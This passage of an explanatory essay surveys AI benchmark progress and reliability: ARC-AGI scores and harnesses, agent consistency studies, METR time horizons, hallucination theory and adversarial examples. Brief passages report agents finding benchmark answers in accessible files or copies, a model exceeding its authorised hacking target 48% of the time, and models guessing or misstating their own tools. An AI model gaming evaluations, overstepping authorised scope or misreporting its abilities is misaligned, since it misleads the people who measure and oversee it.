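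Some of these declines reversed in bigger models, although extending the trends in 2022 would have predicted further decline. In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (2022), Wei and colleagues tested Google's PaLM models, which had up to 540 billion parameters. On six of the eleven tasks, performance fell with size at first and then rose, while on four it was still falling. GPT-4 later answered every question in the gambling task correctly.

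Wei and colleagues suggested that such tasks contain an easier, misleading task as well as the real one. A small model can do neither, so it guesses. A medium-sized model can do only the misleading task, and a larger one can do the real task. A kind of error can therefore get worse for several generations and then largely disappear, so neither a rising nor a falling error rate reliably predicts how the next model will do.

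Longer reasoning, like larger size, can cause errors even though it removes many others. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema and colleagues told models that they had an apple and an orange, added a distracting remark about the probability that the apple was a certain variety, and asked how many fruits they had. Claude models of the time became less accurate as they reasoned for longer, because they tried to find a use for the probability. OpenAI's models resisted the distraction better, but made more mistakes when a question resembled a famous problem.

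### Three versions of ARC-AGI

The ARC-AGI benchmarks have probably done more than any others to keep this dispute going. François Chollet, then at Google, published the first in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules differ from puzzle to puzzle, so memorising old ones should help little. GPT-3 scored 0%, and four years later GPT-4o scored about 5%. At the end of 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76%. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scores 98.5%.

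The second version, from 2025, used harder rules. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in that year's competition scored 24%. A year later the winner scored 91.25% and three other teams passed 85%, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). GPT-6 Astra scores 95.0%. The leaderboard lists the human score as 100%, but *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* argues that about 53% would be fairer. If that is right, AI systems passed ordinary people on these puzzles well before their scores approached 100%.

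ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, replaced the grids with small turn-based games. Players aren't told the rules or the goal, so they have to work out both by trying actions, then plan how to win. To check that people could do this, the organisers gave each participant one attempt at a game they hadn't seen before. They kept only games that at least two people had beaten, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. An AI's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people, so trying every possibility earns a low score.

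At first the models could barely play. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize compared the models' reasoning with a correct strategy for each game. A common fault was that a model correctly noticed what one action did but drew the wrong conclusion about how the game worked. That is very close to what Marcus means by lacking a model of the world.

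In July, OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, still scored only 7.8%. The company's researchers examined its attempts and concluded that much of the trouble came from the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each turn with only a record of its moves and brief notes. When the record grew too long, the harness deleted the oldest part. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two changes. One kept the reasoning between moves, and the other, called compaction, summarised old material instead of deleting it. Together they raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

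Chollet accepted these settings as fair because OpenAI had not built them for the benchmark and offers them to all its customers. He ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the games, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The ARC Prize Foundation now publishes two scores, one from each of two harnesses. The standard harness treats all models alike and lets them carry forward only the notes they write. The other, the "provider adapter", uses the developer's own memory features.

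| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | not reported |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |

GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in September 2026, less than six months after the benchmark launched. With the adapter, Astra took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. The comparison is demanding because the organisers took the median only from people who had finished the level. Once a model had worked out a game's mechanics, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. The organisers had expected AI to need many more actions than people even after it learned to win, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

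On these games, the model succeeds on fresh examples and beats the human standard, at least when it has its usual memory. ARC Prize calls this "meaningful progress towards generalization" but says it is "not claiming that it is AGI". The games are small and involve no chance, and each has fixed rules and a definite goal. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, which no model in the table does.

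The foundation is preparing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027. According to Faisal, it will test whether systems can come up with new ideas, which most people would also find difficult. In this series, at least, new failures have replaced old ones mainly because the designers looked for harder tasks, as Alexander's account would predict.

### What removed the failures

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the 99.9% to OpenAI's test setup, but ARC Prize's own numbers support only part of this. With the standard harness, the score rose by 55 points between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and the adapter added another 37. If the standard harness was the same in both tests, the new model accounts for more of the rise than the new setup. With the same two settings, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached only 38.3% on the public games. Good memory helped both models, but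 Astra made much better use of it.

How to interpret the 37 points depends on what you think a test should measure. A chess player whose memory was wiped after every move, with only a few scribbled notes to go on, would play badly, but nobody would conclude that they didn't understand chess. A critic can reply that a competent player would soon learn to write better notes. Models seem to be learning this too, since Astra already scored 62.7% using its notes and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% using its own.

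For Astra, keeping what it had already worked out mattered more than thinking longer about each move. With the adapter, it scored 96.7% with reasoning turned off and at least 98% at every other setting. With the standard harness, it scored 62.7% at the maximum setting, 35.2% with no reasoning, and 17.5% with a little reasoning. On the first ARC-AGI puzzles, by contrast, reasoning seems to have made most of the difference, since years of making models larger had raised scores little before o3.

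Model size explains the reversals that Wei and colleagues found, because the PaLM models they compared differed mainly in size. It explains much less about results on ARC-AGI. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. GPT-3, which was about 2,300 times larger, solved none of the easier puzzles in the first version.

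The small model's success seems to come from training aimed at the task. The team that won in 2025 with 24% relied heavily on artificial training puzzles. The leading entries also used test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights on a puzzle's examples before it answers. o3's training had included many of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. In late 2025, ARC Prize found that Gemini 3 used the benchmark's usual colour code in its reasoning although the prompt never mentioned colours, so its training data evidently included such puzzles.

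Marcus's complaint about fixing specific known problems therefore partly applies here. But a model trained on thousands of artificial puzzles does more than memorise answers, because the test puzzles have their own rules. People who practise one type of puzzle also get better at new puzzles of that type. Such training can't show whether the skill extends to anything else. The games in ARC-AGI-3 are a better test of that, at least on the first attempt, because each has its own rules and developers had only a few months to prepare for them. OpenAI says its two settings do not target the benchmark, but it has not said what it trained Astra on.

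Tools removed other failures. A chatbot that runs code can multiply large numbers and print 32,767 moves without errors. Marcus argued in 2025, in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, that this is the sort of hybrid he had been calling for, in which a neural network writes a program and an ordinary computer follows its rules. On this view, the errors went away because developers added the symbols he had said were missing.

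GPT-6 Astra gave Marcus a further argument. ARC Prize found that the model kept track of the games in its own compact notation, recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves it planned. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI system was building symbolic models of the world. In a separate test where it could run code, Astra wrote one program to find a route through a maze game with guards, another to handle combat and a third to predict where the patrols would go, and it checked the programs' predictions against what happened on the screen.

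Marcus is right that these are symbols and rules, and that they help. But in the tests with the standard harness, Astra had no code to run and no separate reasoning engine. It wrote its notation as text, as it writes everything else. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 had done something similar in July, turning the games into algebra and writing equations for reflections. If a language model can learn to do this by itself, developers don't have to build symbols in. That undercuts Marcus's claim that language models have only ever-larger sets of data about word sequences.

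Marcus could answer that Astra may contain components nobody outside OpenAI knows about, since the company has not disclosed how it works, and he does complain about that. He also wrote that nobody knows how robust the new ability is, and called that "THE key question". He expects Astra to do best where a computer can check the answers and to have plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. A high score on a fixed set of games can't rule out such trouble, however good Astra's memory is.

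## Do gross errors fall as fast as ability rises?

Because a benchmark score is an average, two systems with the same score can fail in very different ways. Suppose two agents each complete 90% of their tasks. One fails at the same tenth of them every time, so its users soon learn what not to give it. The other fails one attempt in ten at every task, including tasks it did perfectly the day before, and nobody can predict when. We can tell these agents apart by measuring them repeatedly, but not from single examples like those Marcus and Davis collected.

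Such measurements suggest that error rates have fallen fastest for the errors that developers have specifically worked on. According to OpenAI, for example, GPT-6 Astra makes false claims about its own abilities roughly a third as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents have improved much less at getting the same result twice. On open-ended tasks, they have hardly improved at telling which of their answers are wrong.

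### Fifteen models and twelve measures

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The oldest came out in early 2024, and the newest were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The models worked as agents on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. The team used 165 GAIA questions, which require browsing the web, opening files and reasoning through several steps. GAIA's designers reported that people answer 92% of its questions correctly. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent talks to a customer, consults a database and can rebook flights or issue refunds. The team used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found mistakes in the other 24.

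Each agent attempted each task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail with 20% probability, and changed details such as date formats. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Another model, GPT-4o, then checked the record for broken rules, such as a refund of the wrong amount.

From this they calculated twelve measures, each from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. The last column gives the range across the 15 agents in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which averages the two benchmarks.

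| Dimension | Measure | What it captures | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Do repeated attempts all pass or all fail? | 0.55–0.87 |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | Do attempts use the same kinds of action? | 0.77–0.90 |
| Consistency | Order of actions | Do they use them in the same order? | 0.58–0.78 |
| Consistency | Resources | Do attempts cost about the same? | 0.68–0.81 |
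| Robustness | Faults | Does accuracy hold up when tools fail? | 0.81–1.00 |
| Robustness | Environment | Does it hold up when formats change? | 0.82–1.00 |
| Robustness | Wording | Does it hold up when instructions are reworded? | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | Is the agent right 80% of the time when 80% confident? | 0.36–0.93 |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Is it more confident when right than when wrong? | 0.54–0.75 |
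| Predictability | Brier score | How close is its confidence to the actual result? | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | On what share of tasks does it break no rule? | 0.67–0.99 |
| Safety | Harm severity | How mild are the violations that do occur? | 0.39–0.88 |

Outcome consistency is closest to what people usually mean by reliability. If an agent passes a task a fraction *p* of the time, the task scores (2*p* − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task passed 5 times in 10 scores 0, and one passed 9 times in 10 scores 0.64. A task that the agent always passes or always fails scores 1, because the score depends only on how consistent the results are.

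The scores are easier to interpret when converted to the chance that two attempts at the same task turn out differently. The formula equals 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), and for independent attempts that chance is 2*p*(1 − *p*). For the most consistent agent, which scored 0.87, a random pair of the five attempts at a task had different outcomes about 8% of the time. For the least consistent, which scored 0.55, the figure was about 28%. The requests are identical, so an agent that passes one attempt and fails another has shown that it can do the task.

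An earlier version of the study gave lower scores. *New Paper*, a blog post about that version by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, put outcome consistency between 30% and 75%. Four readers then found that the formula mistakenly gave a task zero unless all five attempts agreed. The old numbers still measure the share of tasks on which an agent passed every time or failed every time.

### How far reliability lags

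Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of releases, but overall reliability (the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score) rose only slightly. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced.

The gains were uneven. Calibration improved noticeably, and the newest models broke far fewer rules, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Most agents coped well when a tool crashed, which a person would find much harder to deal with than a reworded request. Yet some did markedly worse when the same request came in different words, say "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".

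Whether the overall gain in reliability counts as small depends partly on the scale. The least accurate agent completed 16.7% of its tasks and the most accurate completed 80.0%, so the most accurate failed about three-quarters less often. Their overall reliability scores were 0.69 and 0.85, so the most accurate agent's shortfall from a perfect score was about half as large. By this measure reliability improved, though more slowly than accuracy. The four most reliable agents were also the four most accurate, which counts against treating reliability and ability as separate.

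Most of that gain in reliability, however, comes from the Brier score, which depends on accuracy. An agent that always reports 100% confidence gets a Brier score equal to its accuracy. The most accurate agent scored 0.81, hardly more than the 0.80 it would have scored by always reporting 100% confidence. Its Brier score was 0.38 higher than the least accurate agent's, but its consistency and robustness were each only 0.05 higher. On this evidence, the conclusion that reliability lags behind accuracy is better supported than the overall scores suggest.

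Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues think larger models vary more from one attempt to the next because they know more ways of solving a problem. Part of the pattern probably comes from how consistency is measured. The least accurate agent varied the most in which actions it took and in what order, but it had the fifth-highest outcome consistency of the fifteen agents because it nearly always failed.

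Mathematically, high enough accuracy guarantees reliability. An agent that passes 99% of its attempts can't score below 0.96 on outcome consistency, however its failures are spread. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan accept this but think that an agent working alone in a high-stakes job would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before it stopped mattering how the agent fails. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course for that. They reject a straight-line extension of the current trend, which would bring perfect reliability in three years, because, like Karpathy, they expect each tenfold reduction in failures to be as hard as the one before.

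The study covers only two benchmarks, with one agent design for each, and relies on a language model to judge safety. It also counts failures of every sort, many of which are not gross errors. A competent clerk would almost never skip an identity check, but missing a fact scattered over several websites is an ordinary mistake. The benchmarks also needed repair. Some agents found GAIA's answers in a file they could open or on websites that hosted copies, until the researchers blocked both.

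Above all, the study doesn't include GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable or Gemini 4. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored below 1% on the ARC-AGI-3 games, which later models have mastered, so it would be rash to assume they are just as inconsistent.

Safety, one aspect of reliability, improved much faster than the ability to use a computer between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, the score rose by about a tenth, from 65.7% to 72.6%. On OpenAI's benchmark for safe computer use, the rate of bad outcomes fell by nearly nine-tenths, from 22.0% to 2.4%. In another test, which gave models difficult or impossible hacking tasks, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. Rabanser and colleagues had seen calibration and safety improve while consistency stayed flat, and suspected that developers can reduce specific failures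 by training against them. The results for Astra are what one would expect if that is true.

### Task lengths at 50% and 80%

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives two task lengths for each model, one at which it succeeds half the time and one at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Length is measured by the time a skilled person needs to do the task. If ability were improving faster than reliability, the 80% length would grow more slowly than the 50% length.

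| Model (all 2025) | Succeeds 50% of the time | Succeeds 80% of the time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 3.9 |
| o3 | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |

The figures for o3 and GPT-5 come from METR, as reported in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) on the forum LessWrong. In about half a year, the 50% length grew 2.3-fold and the 80% length 1.7-fold. Three models are too few to establish a trend, though, and METR finds that the long-run trends for the two lengths are very similar. It expects the lengths for higher success rates to grow similarly, but does not report a 99% length, which would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

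If both lengths keep growing at the same pace, models will fail any given task less and less often. A model with a much greater range would rarely fail a job that GPT-5 failed one time in five. But people also give better models longer jobs. Someone who always gives a model the longest task it can do 80% of the time will see one failure in five with every generation. This may be why users often notice less improvement in reliability than the measurements show.

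The newest lengths are much less certain. In March 2026, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* put the 50% length for Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explained that the benchmark had too few very long tasks that the best models still failed. METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. It considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

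Reanalyses support the trend more strongly than the individual lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but the lengths themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined how the difficulty of a task for AI depends on the time it takes a person, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so agents were about as likely to fail a 2-minute task as a half-hour one. That looks like jaggedness, although it may also reflect which short tasks METR included. All three 80% lengths in the table fall in this flat range, so a slight change in ability could move them a lot.

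METR's update of 20 November 2026, which included much longer and more open-ended tasks, found that capabilities relevant to AI research "are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). The gains were clearest where a computer can check the result. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff judged none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). This is a shortfall in judgement, like Hong's finding that no model met Epoch AI's standard for employees, and competent people also design useless tests.

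Agents seem to manage much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with METR-style task lengths that he estimated from the models' scores on a general capability index. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The ratios compare different tasks with different definitions of success, so they don't mean that agents make 33 times as many errors at work. But their direction is consistent with METR's own warning that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs, and that agents do substantially worse when a person, rather than an automatic test, judges the whole result.

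### Random errors and stubborn ones

A 50% success rate can include both tasks that a model always fails and tasks that it fails only sometimes. METR found that, among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Researchers at Anthropic asked which kind of failure becomes more common as tasks get longer and models get larger.

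*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides a model's error into bias, a steady tendency towards a particular wrong answer, and variance, the scatter between one attempt and the next. For numerical answers, the average squared error equals bias² + variance. If the right answer is 10, a model that always answers 12 has a bias of 2 and no variance, so its squared error is 4. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half averages 10, so it has no bias, but its variance and average squared error are both 4. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

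They found that the longer models spent reasoning or acting, the more of their error came from variance, even among tasks of similar difficulty. Larger models tended to be more coherent on easy tasks, but on hard ones their errors were often at least as random as those of smaller models. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a step-by-step mathematical procedure. As these networks grew, they learned the procedure's goal faster than they learned to carry it out reliably, so variance came to account for most of the remaining error.

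The researchers mainly wanted to know whether a dangerous AI would pursue a wrong goal consistently or fail more like an industrial accident, but their results also bear on gross errors. Retries and majority votes can remove random errors, as MAKER's million correct moves showed, but not an error that the model makes every time. If failures on long tasks are mostly random, these methods could help more than GPT-5's repeated failures on a third of its tasks suggest. An agent can fail the same task in a different way each time, so repeated failure doesn't prove that it keeps making the same mistake.

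Random errors are a problem for both of the other views. A model that gets something right four times in five doesn't simply lack the relevant knowledge, so a missing concept is a poor explanation for the fifth, failed attempt. Larger models have more knowledge, but their answers on hard tasks don't vary less from one attempt to the next, so one can't count on growth alone to remove random errors.

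### When models stopped declining to answer

In 2024 *Nature* published *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues. They compared models from three families, including OpenAI's from GPT-3 to GPT-4, on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and rearranging information. They sorted the replies into correct, incorrect and avoidant, which means the reply doesn't really answer, for example by changing the subject or declining.

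Larger models with more training on human feedback gave more correct answers and avoided far fewer questions, but they answered many of the questions that earlier models had avoided incorrectly. In an invented example, an old model gets 30 out of 100 questions right, avoids 50 and gets 20 wrong, while its successor gets 60 right, avoids 5 and gets 35 wrong. The successor gives twice as many correct answers, but someone who believes everything it writes will pick up 15 more falsehoods than with the old model.

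Zhou and colleagues also found that models made fewer mistakes on questions that people consider easy, but no questions were so easy that users could rely on a correct answer. The models had improved mostly on harder questions. When people checked the answers, they often accepted wrong ones as correct.

The title overstates the result, since anyone who needed an answer was better off with the larger models. The study is also out of date, because it predates reasoning models and the newest model it tested was GPT-4. But it did find that training a model to be helpful can make it less likely to decline questions it can't answer, a problem that accuracy scores don't show.

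### Why a model that always answers must fabricate

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala gave a mathematical reason why language models fabricate. Their argument is about arbitrary facts, such as a person's birthday, that nobody can work out from other facts. If such a fact wasn't in a model's training text, the model has to guess.

Suppose a training text contains 10,000 statements of people's birthdays in random order, and 2,000 of them are about someone mentioned only once. The chance that the next statement is about someone new is then about 20%. This is because each of the 10,000 statements was equally likely to come last, and the last one would have introduced a new person only if it was one of those 2,000. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate, after I. J. Good and Alan Turing.

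If the trained model is then asked for birthdays from the same mix of people, about a fifth of the questions will be about someone whose birthday it has never seen, and a guess has about one chance in 365 of being right. A model that always answers will be wrong about 20% of the time, even if it perfectly remembers everything it has read. More text helps with the people already mentioned, but it also adds new people who are mentioned only once. This is another case of LeCun's long tail, and here better understanding wouldn't help, because a birthday can't be worked out from other facts.

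A model could in principle avoid this by repeating only birthdays it has seen. But pre-training discourages that, because the −log *p* penalty is enormous when the model gave the true next word almost no probability. A model that ruled out every unfamiliar birthday would incur that penalty whenever one appeared. To keep its loss low, the model has to be calibrated, which here means giving unfamiliar birthdays a total probability that roughly matches how often they appear. When it generates text, it will produce unfamiliar birthdays at about that rate, and nearly all of them will be false.

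In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues extended the argument by showing that generating true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Any text generator can also be used to classify statements, by accepting those to which it gives a high probability. So if a model's probabilities can't separate true statements from plausible false ones, its output will contain false ones. Apart from small corrections, the rate of false output is at least twice the error rate of this classification. The result covers facts that are learnable in principle but that a particular model has learned badly, such as how many times a letter occurs in a word.

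### Why training doesn't remove it

A model can still reply that it doesn't know, so the 20% in the example is a lower limit only for a model that always answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues point out that a program with a stored list of answers, a calculator and "I don't know" for everything else would never fabricate. They blame the persistence of fabrication largely on how developers grade models.

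Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Developers who use these scores to choose between versions of a model will tend to end up with one that guesses.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With *t* = 75%, a wrong answer loses three points. If a model is 90% sure, its expected score from answering is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points. At 50%, the expected score is 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1, so it should abstain. In general, answering raises the expected score only if the model's confidence is above *t*.

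Models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how often they give false answers, as a comparison in the announcement accompanying the 2025 paper shows. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and declined to answer 1%. A small version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined 52%. Although o4-mini was slightly more accurate, it gave nearly three times as many false answers. If each percent right added a point and each percent wrong subtracted one, o4-mini would score −51 and the newer model −4.

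The rate of wrong answers fell by about two-thirds between two models that knew roughly the same amount. That is good evidence that fabrication can fall without an increase in knowledge. It is also the opposite of what Zhou and colleagues found in earlier models, where wrong answers replaced non-answers.

In November 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis introduced AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of 6,000 questions that takes a point off for a wrong answer and nothing for an abstention. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered about 53% correctly, well ahead of the other models at the time. On the questions it didn't get right, it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining 88% of the time, which comes to about 41 wrong answers and 6 abstentions in every 100 questions. Its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered fewer questions correctly, but on those it didn't get right, it gave a wrong answer instead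 of abstaining about as often.

In results from September 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 12.2% on OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark and GPT-6 Astra scored 4.2% (lower is better). The benchmark seems to cover a narrower type of fabrication, in which a model makes false claims about what it can do or has access to, rather than about the world. An agent that claims to have a tool it lacks is making a gross error, because a competent person knows which tools they have. Developers can also check such claims automatically, which makes them easier to train against than invented biographies or court citations.

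### Knowing when to stay silent

Abstaining makes a model's remaining answers more accurate only if its confidence helps separate right answers from wrong ones. An agent that is right 80% of the time might decline the fifth of its tasks where its confidence is lowest. If its confidence separates right from wrong perfectly, every remaining answer is correct. But 20% of the remaining answers are still wrong if its confidence carries no information, and the agent is less useful because it completes fewer tasks.

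Rabanser and colleagues call this ability discrimination. They measure it as the chance that an agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. The highest score in Princeton's tracker is 0.75, and the most accurate of the 15 agents scored only 0.54. On τ-bench, most agents would have gained nothing by declining the tasks they were least confident about. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. On GAIA, discrimination hasn't improved noticeably, and in some of the newest models it has got worse.

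Calibration improved over the same period, but a well-calibrated agent may still be unable to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. An agent that reports 80% confidence in every answer, and is right 80% of the time, is perfectly calibrated but gives its user no idea which answers to check. Kalai and Vempala's theory is consistent with this. It explains why a model must sometimes guess and how grading could stop rewarding guesses, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will recognise when it is guessing.

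A sceptic could fairly argue that recognising what one doesn't know is part of understanding. If so, preventing fabrication may require understanding, even though its cause is simple and has nothing to do with understanding. The small GPT-5 model already avoids many false answers by abstaining, but it still got more of the SimpleQA questions wrong than right.

People have to catch the remaining errors, and that may be getting harder. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* quotes Berkeley computer scientist Dan Klein, who calls language models "plausibility engines" because developers optimise them for things other than truth. Axios also describes a March 2026 paper on service workers who didn't check AI-generated material, mainly because nobody around them was paying attention to the errors. Less checking could cancel out a large improvement in a model. If a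 model fabricates 12 times in 100 answers and its user catches 90% of the fabrications, an average of 1.2 get through. If a better model fabricates only 4 times, but its user has relaxed and catches 60%, an average of 1.6 get through.

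## Do failures remain when someone searches for them?

Failures can be easy to find even when they are rare. Suppose a system fails on one input in a million. A tester who tries 10,000 random inputs has about a 1% chance of seeing a failure. But a tester who can tell whether a small change to the input brings the system closer to failing can keep only the changes that do, and may find a failure in far fewer tries. Researchers call an input designed to make a system fail an adversarial input.

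Failures found by searching are relevant to the sceptics' claim because they can show what a system has learned. A network that has learned a rule and one that has learned a shortcut may give the same answers in every ordinary case and differ only in rare ones. A search is the quickest way to find those rare cases.

### Changes that people can hardly see

Training normally adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) instead left the weights alone and adjusted a picture to increase the error. A change that people could hardly see was enough to make the network mislabel the picture. The same change could also make another network mislabel it, even one trained on different pictures.

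Small changes to a picture can make a network mislabel it because there are so many of them. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures of ten kinds of thing, such as cats and ships, uses 3,072 numbers per picture. In the usual test, an attacker may change each number by up to about 3% of its range. One such change does almost nothing, but the attacker can choose all 3,072 so that their effects add up. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) describes a network that labels 94.78% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, but none after an attack.

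Most defences have failed as soon as attackers adapted to them. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), researchers got past ten methods of detecting altered pictures, then seven of nine defences from a 2018 conference, then all thirteen they tested from 2018 to 2020. The main exception is adversarial training, in which developers alter pictures to fool the network during training and teach it the right labels for them.

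In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues examined whether scaling up adversarial training would solve the problem. Their best network correctly labelled 73.71% of CIFAR-10 pictures altered to fool it, a record at the time. By extrapolating from networks of different sizes, they estimated that matching people would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips then available. They also predicted that accuracy would level off near 90%, however much computation was used.

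People did no better than that. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 pictures that had fooled the network and got many of them wrong too. Assuming they would have got all the other pictures right, their average score was 90.46%. The team judged that 727 of the pictures no longer clearly matched their labels. Without those, the network scored 79.49% and people 96.46%, so the network still made nearly six times as many errors. This comparison favors people, though, because the attack targeted only the network.

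Two years later, the record had hardly improved. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 networks from the main public leaderboard for this test, and the most robust scored 75.28%. None of them is newer than 2024, so the lack of progress may reflect fading interest in the benchmark. But *Position* (2025), a paper for a leading machine learning conference in 2026, still describes such "toy" problems as largely unsolved.

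Training a network to resist attack also makes it less accurate on ordinary pictures. Bunzel's most robust network gets 93.6% of them right, while the best network without such training gets 99.5%, so the robust one makes about 13 times as many errors. Part of this gap comes from other differences between the two networks. On average, the robust networks are 7.6 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

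### What a network accepts as a cat

Salvatore and colleagues have an explanation for why these attacks are so easy. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a network was at least 90% confident that the image showed, for example, a cat. The results usually still looked like noise to people. Photographs of cats vary in only about 10 to 20 independent ways, but the pictures that an ordinary network classified as cats varied in about 3,060 ways, out of a possible 3,072. Its "cat" category therefore extends in nearly every direction in which a picture can vary. Its other categories do too, so a tiny change can move almost any picture from one category into another. Among 18 networks, those that resisted attacks better had narrower categories, but even for the best network, the pictures in a category varied in about 250 ways.

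Training only required these networks to tell ten kinds of thing apart. It didn't include noise, so nothing in it taught them that noise is not a cat. Mistaking noise for a cat therefore doesn't show that they never learned what a cat is.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, avoided this objection by searching only among pictures from an image generator, all of which contained something like an object. They took four adversarially trained networks and found 1,008 pictures on which two of them disagreed. One might label a picture a lion and the other a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each network agreed with people about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%), whereas the majority of the other participants predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time.

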